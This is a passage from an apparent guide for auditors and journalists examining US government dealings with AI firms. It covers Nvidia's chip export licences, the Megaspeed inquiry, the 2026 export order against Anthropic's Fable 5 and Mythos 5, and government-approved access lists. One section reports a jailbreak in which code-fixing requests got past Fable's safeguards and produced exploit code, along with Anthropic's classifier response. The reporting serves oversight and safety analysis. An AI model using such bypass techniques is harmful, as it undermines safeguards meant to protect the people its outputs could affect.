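The constitutional objection has a strong precedent. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exporters. The government called it a fee for using ports, but the Court found that a charge based on the cargo's value did not fairly match the services an exporter used. A flat 15% of revenue has the same weakness. The government could reply that Nvidia agreed to pay, though a court might doubt that a company agrees freely when it needs the government's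 permission to sell. The government could also argue that H20s made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China were never exported from an American state, which is harder to dismiss.

The administration did not settle these questions for the H20. In August 2025 the White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. For the H200, the administration instead used a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips, which Trump imposed in January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act. That section lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The importer owes the tariff to the customs service when the chips enter the United States, so on its face it is neither a licence fee nor an export tax.

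The objection to the tariff is that the chips enter the country only because the licence conditions require it. Tang and Tran write that BIS had the chips pass through an American laboratory so that the tariff would apply. BIS said the tests would verify the chips' "performance and security", as quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The White House exempted chips imported for several American uses, including data centres in the United States, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that are about to leave. Routing them through America also weakens the government's argument about Taiwan, because a chip that leaves an American laboratory for China is exported from a state. Teter's testimony that the administration wanted more money for the Treasury could help a challenger show that the real purpose was to tax exports. A court could still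 uphold the tariff if it considered only the form of the charge.

But someone would have to bring the case. Nvidia has the clearest right to sue, but it depends on the same government for its licences. A taxpayer or legislator would struggle to show a court that the charge had injured them personally.

An auditor also needs to know what the percentage applies to. MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China* describes the government's share as 25% of profits, while other accounts describe it as 25% of revenue. The tariff applies to the declared value of the import. Suppose Nvidia declares a batch of chips at $80 million, sells it for $100 million and makes a profit of $50 million. The government would receive $12.5 million from a share of profit, $25 million from a share of revenue, or $20 million from the tariff. The auditor can find the amount actually paid in customs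 records.

### The Gulf licences

The licences for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are harder to follow because politicians announced large totals long before BIS approved the shipments. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the rest to American companies.

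The approvals that followed in 2025 were much smaller. The Microsoft figures below come from the company and the others from the Commerce Department:

| Recipient | Destination | Approval | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Emirates | Under President Biden | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s |
| Microsoft | Emirates | September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, supplied as GB300s |
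| G42 | Emirates | November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |

G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, each received permission for considerably more computing power than Microsoft did in September 2025, even though Microsoft's figure of 60,400 is the largest. Its figure is in A100s, which date from 2020, and theirs are in GB300s, each of which does the work of several A100s. "Up to" also means that the number delivered may be lower.

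Partnership announcements don't reliably show who holds a licence, because any of several companies in a project might apply for it, including the chip designer, the server maker or the cloud operator. For example, OpenAI, Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank joined G42 in a project called Stargate UAE, and Elon Musk's xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. The Commerce Department said its approvals for G42 and Humain depended on strict security and reporting requirements, which BIS would oversee. An auditor would ask BIS for those requirements and for the first reports filed under them.

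Critics allege a conflict of interest in the Emirati approvals. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX, a state-backed investment company. In May 2025, two weeks before the chip agreement, news emerged that MGX would make a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The New York Times examined the two deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that, days before Trump took office, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

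The White House denied any conflict of interest, and World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had any part in the sale of the stake. Trump said that his sons handled the business. These denials are about who arranged the investment, and don't establish whether officials who handled the chip approvals knew of it. BIS's referral records and the officials' ethics filings might help to show whether they did.

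### Megaspeed and the question of enforcement

A company can also benefit if officials are slow to enforce the rules against one of its customers. Democrats in Congress are asking whether that happened with Megaspeed, the Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China.

The official account is a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The rival account comes from The New York Times, which Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes at length. Together with Teter's testimony, they give this sequence:

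| Date | Event | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Official |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | Official |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and question its chief executive | Official |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Official, but Teter could not recall it |
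| August 2025 | Teter emails the investigators and says that Kessler has given Nvidia permission to contact them | Reported |
| October 2025 | Teter orders a block on sales after an Nvidia team cannot complete a check in Malaysia | Sworn |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead | Official, but the date is reported |

If Teter is right about the date of the block, Nvidia could have spent four more months supplying a customer under investigation. Nvidia's order and shipping records for those months should show whether it did.

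The August email is the most disputed event. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case strictly by the book. Investigators often speak to companies about a case, but the newspaper reported that these agents were alarmed because Nvidia had invoked their superior's name, and that some thought his contact with Nvidia could taint the case.

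Teter testified that he spoke to Megaspeed's lawyer at the direction of Huang and two other executives, and then phoned Kessler. Huang had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter was speculating about Huang's motives, and the summary comes from the committee's Republican majority. Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips or that the executive was a spy (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

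The evidence does not show that Nvidia had Commerce's inquiry closed, though headlines saying that Commerce "halted" it can give that impression. BIS cannot bring criminal charges, so it has to hand a criminal case to the Justice Department at some point. The newspaper's sources said that officials moved this one quickly to protect it from being compromised. The joint statement places the transfer after the June inspection and does not mention the email. If investigators in Congress can obtain the Justice Department's request that Commerce pause its work, it should show the date and the reason.

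The Commerce Department replied that it has been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, which had found no public charges by 1 December 2026. The two departments also said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. That responds to a general accusation of lax enforcement but does not explain how officials treated Megaspeed. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* makes a wider accusation, also from unnamed sources, that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI.

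In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Departments of War and State, and the US Trade Representative had for months backed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that Commerce "has the pen" (EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026)). Trump said that Lutnick "might have delayed it". Bessent was in a public row with Lutnick and so had a motive to blame him, but the other agencies should have records that confirm or refute his claim. Separately, Singapore's government asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received limited information or assistance.

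### Huang's return and the inquiries in Congress

Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 over the relationship and returned 11 days later, after Trump pressed hard for his reinstatement (The Straits Times, *US Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify to Congress in Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Trump, who had bargained with Huang over the price of Nvidia's licences, thus helped decide who would run the company. If Huang owes his job partly to Trump, he may find it harder to refuse the administration's next request, such as another payment with no legal basis.

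Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's board had created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, and that the company had added a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang. Huang did not say whom the compliance officer will report to. If that is also Huang, the new committee will need direct access to the compliance staff, since Teter testified that Huang had withheld information even from him. The committee's charter and minutes would show whether it has that access.

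Several groups in Congress are now seeking records and testimony:

- On 4 November the Republican chairs of the House China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked Huang to attend a closed briefing.
- On 12 November the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia (Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*).
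- Democrats are also examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the Megaspeed inquiry, while Lutnick's family finances face separate scrutiny (Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026)).
- Huang gave the House an interview on 1 December and testified to the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

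Mast said that Teter's testimony "absolutely" contradicted Huang (Paoletto (2026), in *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). One difference is over when Huang learned that Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed. Teter said he told Huang "right away". The Justice Department has also subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness (Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). This means prosecutors want the company's evidence, but it does not make Nvidia a suspect.

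Some questions may go unanswered. Teter said that his lawyer had received a White House instruction on executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep certain communications from Congress. Nvidia's counsel would not say who had sent it or what authority it cited. Bardella suggests that Congress first obtain the letter containing that instruction, then the legal analysis behind the 15% and the Megaspeed inspection data that Teter said he was willing to share.

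Lutnick has agreed to answer the Senate Banking Committee's questions under oath on 17 December. The White House denies having tried to stop him and says Trump has complete confidence in him. News reports describe a closed interview, but the committee's chair, Tim Scott, told colleagues it would be an open session. The Commerce Department has promised to release a public transcript soon afterwards. Democrats take control of both chambers a few weeks later, so they will run the committee and could follow up if Lutnick's answers fall short (Mollman (2026), in *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*).

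## How to examine a government list of who may use an AI model

A frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) usually runs on its developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can therefore choose which organisations can use it. In June 2026 the US government began to take a direct part in that choice when it sent an export-control order to Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

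A place on a government's list of permitted users is a state privilege. A bank with access to a model that is good at finding software flaws might repair its systems weeks before a rival bank without access. Such a list also affects developers, because a company whose model the government holds back loses sales to rivals whose models stay on the market.

### Project Glasswing and the executive order

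Anthropic, a private company, drew up the first list. In April 2026 it decided that its new Mythos model was too dangerous for public release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic let only a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government test the model, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that people had missed for decades. Giving defenders access first gives them time to fix such flaws before attackers have equally good tools. But it also let a private company decide which organisations could protect themselves first.

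Anyone comparing lists should note the exact model version. HSF Kramer calls the April model Mythos 5, but Anthropic says it released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so the April and June partners may not be the same.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a part in choosing the partners. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It has four steps:

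1. Agencies devise classified tests of models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, the organisations that will have early access.

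The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although HSF Kramer describes the preview as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does. If a developer gave the government 30 days and then limited the model to partners for six weeks, the public would get it 72 days after the preview began.

The order also says that it authorises no mandatory licensing of new models. This clause limits only the powers that the order itself creates, so it is not a promise never to restrict a model. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out, it "does not speak to export controls", and a model designated under the order would be a strong candidate for them. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from a liberal think tank, reads the clause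 more broadly and describes the action against Anthropic ten days after the order as a stark contradiction of it.

### The June 2026 orders, date by date

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic shuts them down worldwide |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
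| 26 June | A second Commerce letter frees Mythos 5 for the entities listed in its Annex A |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

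According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those Anthropic employs. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Earlier letters had usually dealt with particular customers, and Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

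The letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for the entities in Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 entities, including major companies and government agencies. According to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026), it was still unclear the next day which companies were on the list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

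Annex A had a stronger effect than its legal wording suggests. The first letter restricted foreign nationals, which excludes US citizens and permanent residents. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could apparently have served an American company whose users were all citizens, even if Annex A did not name it. Anthropic could not check, so a list of exemptions for foreign employees determined which American organisations could use the model. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data. If it does so widely, a future order could cut off only foreign users. Officials might find such an order easier to issue because it would do less damage at home.

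The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious problems, and staff and computing power for joint research. It described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals. A legislator could compare the promises with the testing agreements Anthropic already had before June to see what officials gained from the order.

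The government still influenced the list after the legal restriction ended. In the same post, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. An auditor should therefore ask for the correspondence after 30 June as well as the letters before it.

### What did the bypass show?

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the company's account with the government's, which came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was Amazon, which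 invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Anthropic's first account, on 12 June, described a narrow technique that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's 30 June account added that in one case Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Three less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and an independent laboratory would need the Amazon report and the prompts to confirm the results.

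Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. More than 80 executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Hoefer (2026) reports in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that one researcher who had seen the underlying work rejected the word "jailbreak" and called it defensive research. These are informed opinions, though some of the signatories probably wanted to use the models in their own work.

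Hoefer identifies two tests the government could have applied. Under the first, it restricts a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do. Anthropic's comparison matters a great deal under this test, because withholding Fable does little good if an attacker can get the same code elsewhere. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough to justify control even if other models have it. The argument for this test is that no one can take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

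Neither test easily explains why the order covered only Anthropic. If the capability in the Amazon report was enough to justify restrictions, the other models that reproduced it should have been restricted too, yet the government reportedly had no plans to do so. Officials could reply that the reported flaws were only a warning. The model behind Fable's safeguards was much more capable than its rivals, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of its abilities. A less flattering explanation is that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

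Official accounts of the reason also differ. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Semafor reported concern that one Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

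According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The best document to request is therefore any CAISI assessment completed before 5:21 pm on 12 June, which would show whether the government's experts supported the order when Lutnick signed it.

### Does export law cover a model that stays on its servers?

The 12 June letter, which Bloomberg published four days later, relies on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Under either provision, the government has to identify a controlled item and an export of it.

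The letter names the two models but does not specify which aspect of them it controls. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter does not identify that item.

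Rozenshtein considers what the controlled item might be. The model's weights fit best because they are the technology itself, but Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. The published regulations still had an entry for certain weights in June, although BIS was not enforcing it and removed it in November. The item might instead be the model's answers, since instructions for building a cyberattack tool could count as technology if the EAR controls the tool. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify a total ban, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them.

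It is also unclear whether using a model remotely releases anything. According to Harvard Law Review, a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code to a foreign person, and under a 2016 BIS rule, potential access is not a release. Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights, architecture or code.

The government's best reply is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review compares it with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Such reconstruction is slow but possible, yet the EAR excludes object code from deemed exports. The comparison helps Anthropic most with foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad can still be an export, although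 Anthropic sent its users neither source code nor object code.

In its 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing, BIS treated remote use as an export only if technology or source code was transferred, which also favours Anthropic. All three opinions were still on its website in late June. An agency may change its position, but, as Mayer Brown observes, BIS seems to assume in the letter that it already had this power.

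In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS needs more authority. That inference is reasonable but not certain, since legislatures sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that is in doubt. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips avoids part of the problem by requiring the licence for the chips, which do cross a border.

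The military-intelligence provision fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including close allies. The letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Officials could argue that a Chinese agent can pose as a Canadian customer and that Anthropic had no quick way to detect this. But that argument does not explain why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew.

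ECRA's clause on emerging technology is a better basis for a worldwide order because it isn't limited to listed countries. It also mentions informing a person that a licence is required, which supports the use of a letter. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. But the clause covers technology that an interagency process has identified under the same section. Kessler's testimony that the letter needed no interagency review may be right about such letters in general, but it doesn't establish whether or when that process identified Anthropic's models.

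Mayer Brown suggests a more even-handed method, in which BIS could publish the technical features that concern it under a category that the export list reserves for new items. Every developer could then see whether its model was covered.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it asked the federal court in Washington, DC, to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded ECRA.

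*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, presents the case as a test of whether an agency may shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. No judge ruled on the legal theory, so the Commerce Department can use it again. Future plaintiffs may also drop their cases, because customers have little reason to keep paying for a lawsuit if the government lifts each order within weeks.

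Anthropic did not sue. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperating may get a company faster and better results than litigating. That may be sound advice for the company, but without a lawsuit its customers and rivals never find out whether the order was lawful.

### GPT-5.6 and later releases

OpenAI's list came from a White House request, not an export order. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 roughly equal to Mythos 5, and that neither had a formal procedure to follow.

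OpenAI released the model to those partners on 26 June, the same day as the Annex A letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI also objected to making this kind of process the norm, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared a general release for 9 July after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. The approved partners therefore had about two weeks' head start.

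OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers stay outside the executive order's process, and that companies now know this. His answer is better evidence of pressure than a critic's description, because he runs the export-control bureau.

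The government finished the framework required by the executive order on 1 August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed it to selected companies that month, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for its release. Seeing the framework early is itself a privilege, because a company that knows which abilities will trigger a review can plan its training and launch dates around it, while a start-up has to guess.

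The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so that analysis and *The Many Open Questions* are not independent criticisms. Because the framework is secret, the public has no official text to check the October and November releases against. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model went through the 30-day preview, or who chose its first users, unless the developer discloses it.

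Launch announcements are a good place to look. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it said it had given the government a preview of the model and the partners' names. If a later announcement leaves this out, a journalist can ask whether the procedure changed or only the wording. Official information has become scarcer. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models soon after the executive order.

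### Four questions to ask about a list

The table sets out what is publicly known about the three arrangements in which the government has had a part.

| Question | Annex A | GPT-5.6 preview | Framework under the executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the criteria? | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Who writes the list? | Lutnick signed it, but who proposed the names is unknown | OpenAI and the White House, in unclear shares | The developer and the government together |
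| How long does it last? | No end date reported, and Lutnick could change it at any time | About two weeks | Up to 30 days for the government, no stated limit for partners |
| What can those left off do? | Ask Anthropic to apply for a licence | No known procedure | The order creates no enforceable rights |

#### What are the criteria?

Under the executive order, early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get help with cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. An auditor with the list could count how many such organisations are on it. If 90 of 100 names were large technology companies and banks, officials would need to explain how that served the order's purpose. They might have a good answer, because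 a large software company that fixes a flaw in its product protects every small hospital that uses it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found no established criteria for trusted partners and proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, publish some based on what an organisation does. Publishing criteria need not reveal the classified tests. As De Mooy points out, export rules have long stated which encryption strengths and computer speeds they control, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The case for keeping the names secret is stronger, since hackers could use a published list to learn whose accounts are worth stealing. Officials could publish the criteria and give the names to a congressional committee.

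#### Who wrote the list?

The first draft of the list, the final version and the dates of any changes would show who chose the names, which a signature does not. They would also show whether an official added a company that the developer had not proposed. OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' names with the government, while news reports said that the government had approved them. OpenAI alone chose the partners if officials merely received the names, but officials shared in the choice if they could strike names out.

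A developer who draws up the list may favour its investors and largest customers, and an official may favour political allies. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical case in which the government names one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's. The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under the framework, the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The Federation recommends that federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, assess the standard.

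#### How long does it last?

The value of a place on the list depends largely on how long the restriction lasts. The order's 30-day period covers only the government's preview, so it is little guide to the restriction's length. De Mooy notes that the GPT-5.6 release left it unclear when the period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends. She proposes a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

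For any list, a researcher should find out when the first partner received access and when everyone else did. Announced dates may be earlier than the dates when access began. Anthropic, for example, received permission for the Annex A entities on 26 June but then had to restore each one's access.

#### What can those left off do?

The June letters imposed a licence requirement, so an organisation left off the list might still have gained access. Anthropic could have applied for a licence to serve it. If the government had refused, it would have had to give reasons and allow an appeal, as it does for ordinary licences. But the exporter normally applies, so the organisation would have depended on Anthropic to do so. OpenAI's partners needed no licence, so an excluded company had no official decision to appeal against.

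The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility of Congress requiring testing of some models by law instead of relying on voluntary arrangements. Until there is a formal procedure, an organisation that wants access can write to both the developer and the responsible agency, ask who made the decision and on what grounds, and keep the replies. If each says the other made the decision, a legislator can ask both to explain the contradiction.

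## How to trace public money and government shareholdings

Reports of "government support" for a company often add contracts, tax breaks, loans and share purchases into one total. That total means little, because the government expects a loan to be repaid but not a grant, and a contract worth "up to" $200 million may pay only $2 million. A ledger lists each item on its own line, with the date, the agency, the recipient's legal name, the type of support, what the government gets in return, and the source document for the figures.

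A ledger also needs three columns for money. The ceiling is the most the government can spend under an agreement, the obligation is what it has legally committed so far, and the payment is what it has handed over. Promises without a signed agreement belong on a separate page.

| Type of support | Where to look | What those records tend to omit |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | USAspending.gov, contract data on SAM.gov, the Pentagon's daily contract notices | Classified work, and software that agencies buy through a reseller or cloud company |
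| Research grants | USAspending.gov, the National Science Foundation's award search | Computer time and data that agencies give instead of cash |
| Tax credits | Company accounts, state budget reports | The amount each company claimed, because tax returns are confidential |
| Loans and guarantees | Energy Department announcements, the credit tables in the President's budget | Benefits to companies that buy from the borrower |
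| Public land and power | Requests for proposals, leases, environmental reviews, utility filings | The market rent, and the AI company behind a property developer |
| Equity | Filings with the SEC, company and agency announcements | Terms agreed with companies that have no listed shares |

Some of the gaps are large. Virginia's legislative auditor found that the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost $928 million in fiscal 2023, but the statewide total does not show how much any one company saved. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft benefits from the loan because it has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years, but a search for loans to Microsoft would miss it.

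### Contract ceilings and one-dollar offers

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, but it committed far less at the start. According to its contract notice for OpenAI, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 when it made the award, about 1% of the ceiling.

OpenAI's agreement is also harder to find than an ordinary contract. It is an "other transaction", an agreement exempt from most procurement rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2023 that USAspending.gov did not cover these agreements. A search there may return nothing for a company that is receiving money, so researchers should also check the contract data on SAM.gov.

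The 2025 ceilings are a poor guide to the contracts' status in late 2026. The Pentagon expected OpenAI's work to finish in July 2026, so an auditor would need the latest contract modification, which should show any extension and the total obligated. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. A federal judge suspended that order in March. For Anthropic, an auditor would need the payments made before and after February, and should record any later agreement for classified networks separately.

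Other deals involve almost no money. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced these prices for AI tools:

| Company | Price per agency | Announced term | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | One year from August 2025 | Original term over |
| Anthropic | $1 | One year from August 2025 | GSA ended the deal in February 2026, and the original term is over |
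| Google | $0.47 | Through 2026 | Final month |
| xAI | $0.42 | 18 months from September 2025 | Due to run until March 2027 |

Deals that give an agency an AI tool for $1 would appear at the bottom of a list sorted by dollar value. They are in effect gifts from the companies to the government, and the companies hope to profit later. Suppose an agency gives 50,000 employees a tool for $1, and they build their work around it for a year. If the company then charges $20 a month for each user, the agency must either pay $12 million a year or move everyone to a rival product. The renewal price is therefore the figure to look for, along with any evidence that the agency compared other suppliers before paying it.

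### Data centres on federal land

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In March 2026 it announced a much larger project with SoftBank at its Portsmouth site in Ohio, with a planned capacity of 10 gigawatts.

Rent is a small part of the cost of a data centre, even if land like this is cheap. A site that already has a power connection and a federal landlord that wants the project built may save a developer a year or more. The lease shows the rent and the term, and the utility's filings show who pays for new power lines. If the utility spreads that cost over all its customers, households help pay for the project through their electricity bills, and no federal record will show it.

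Trump also signed an order in July 2025 telling the Commerce Department to start a programme of financial support for large data centres. The order lists loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives as possible forms. It does not by itself give any company money, so it counts as a promise until an agency signs an award.

### The argument over a federal backstop for OpenAI

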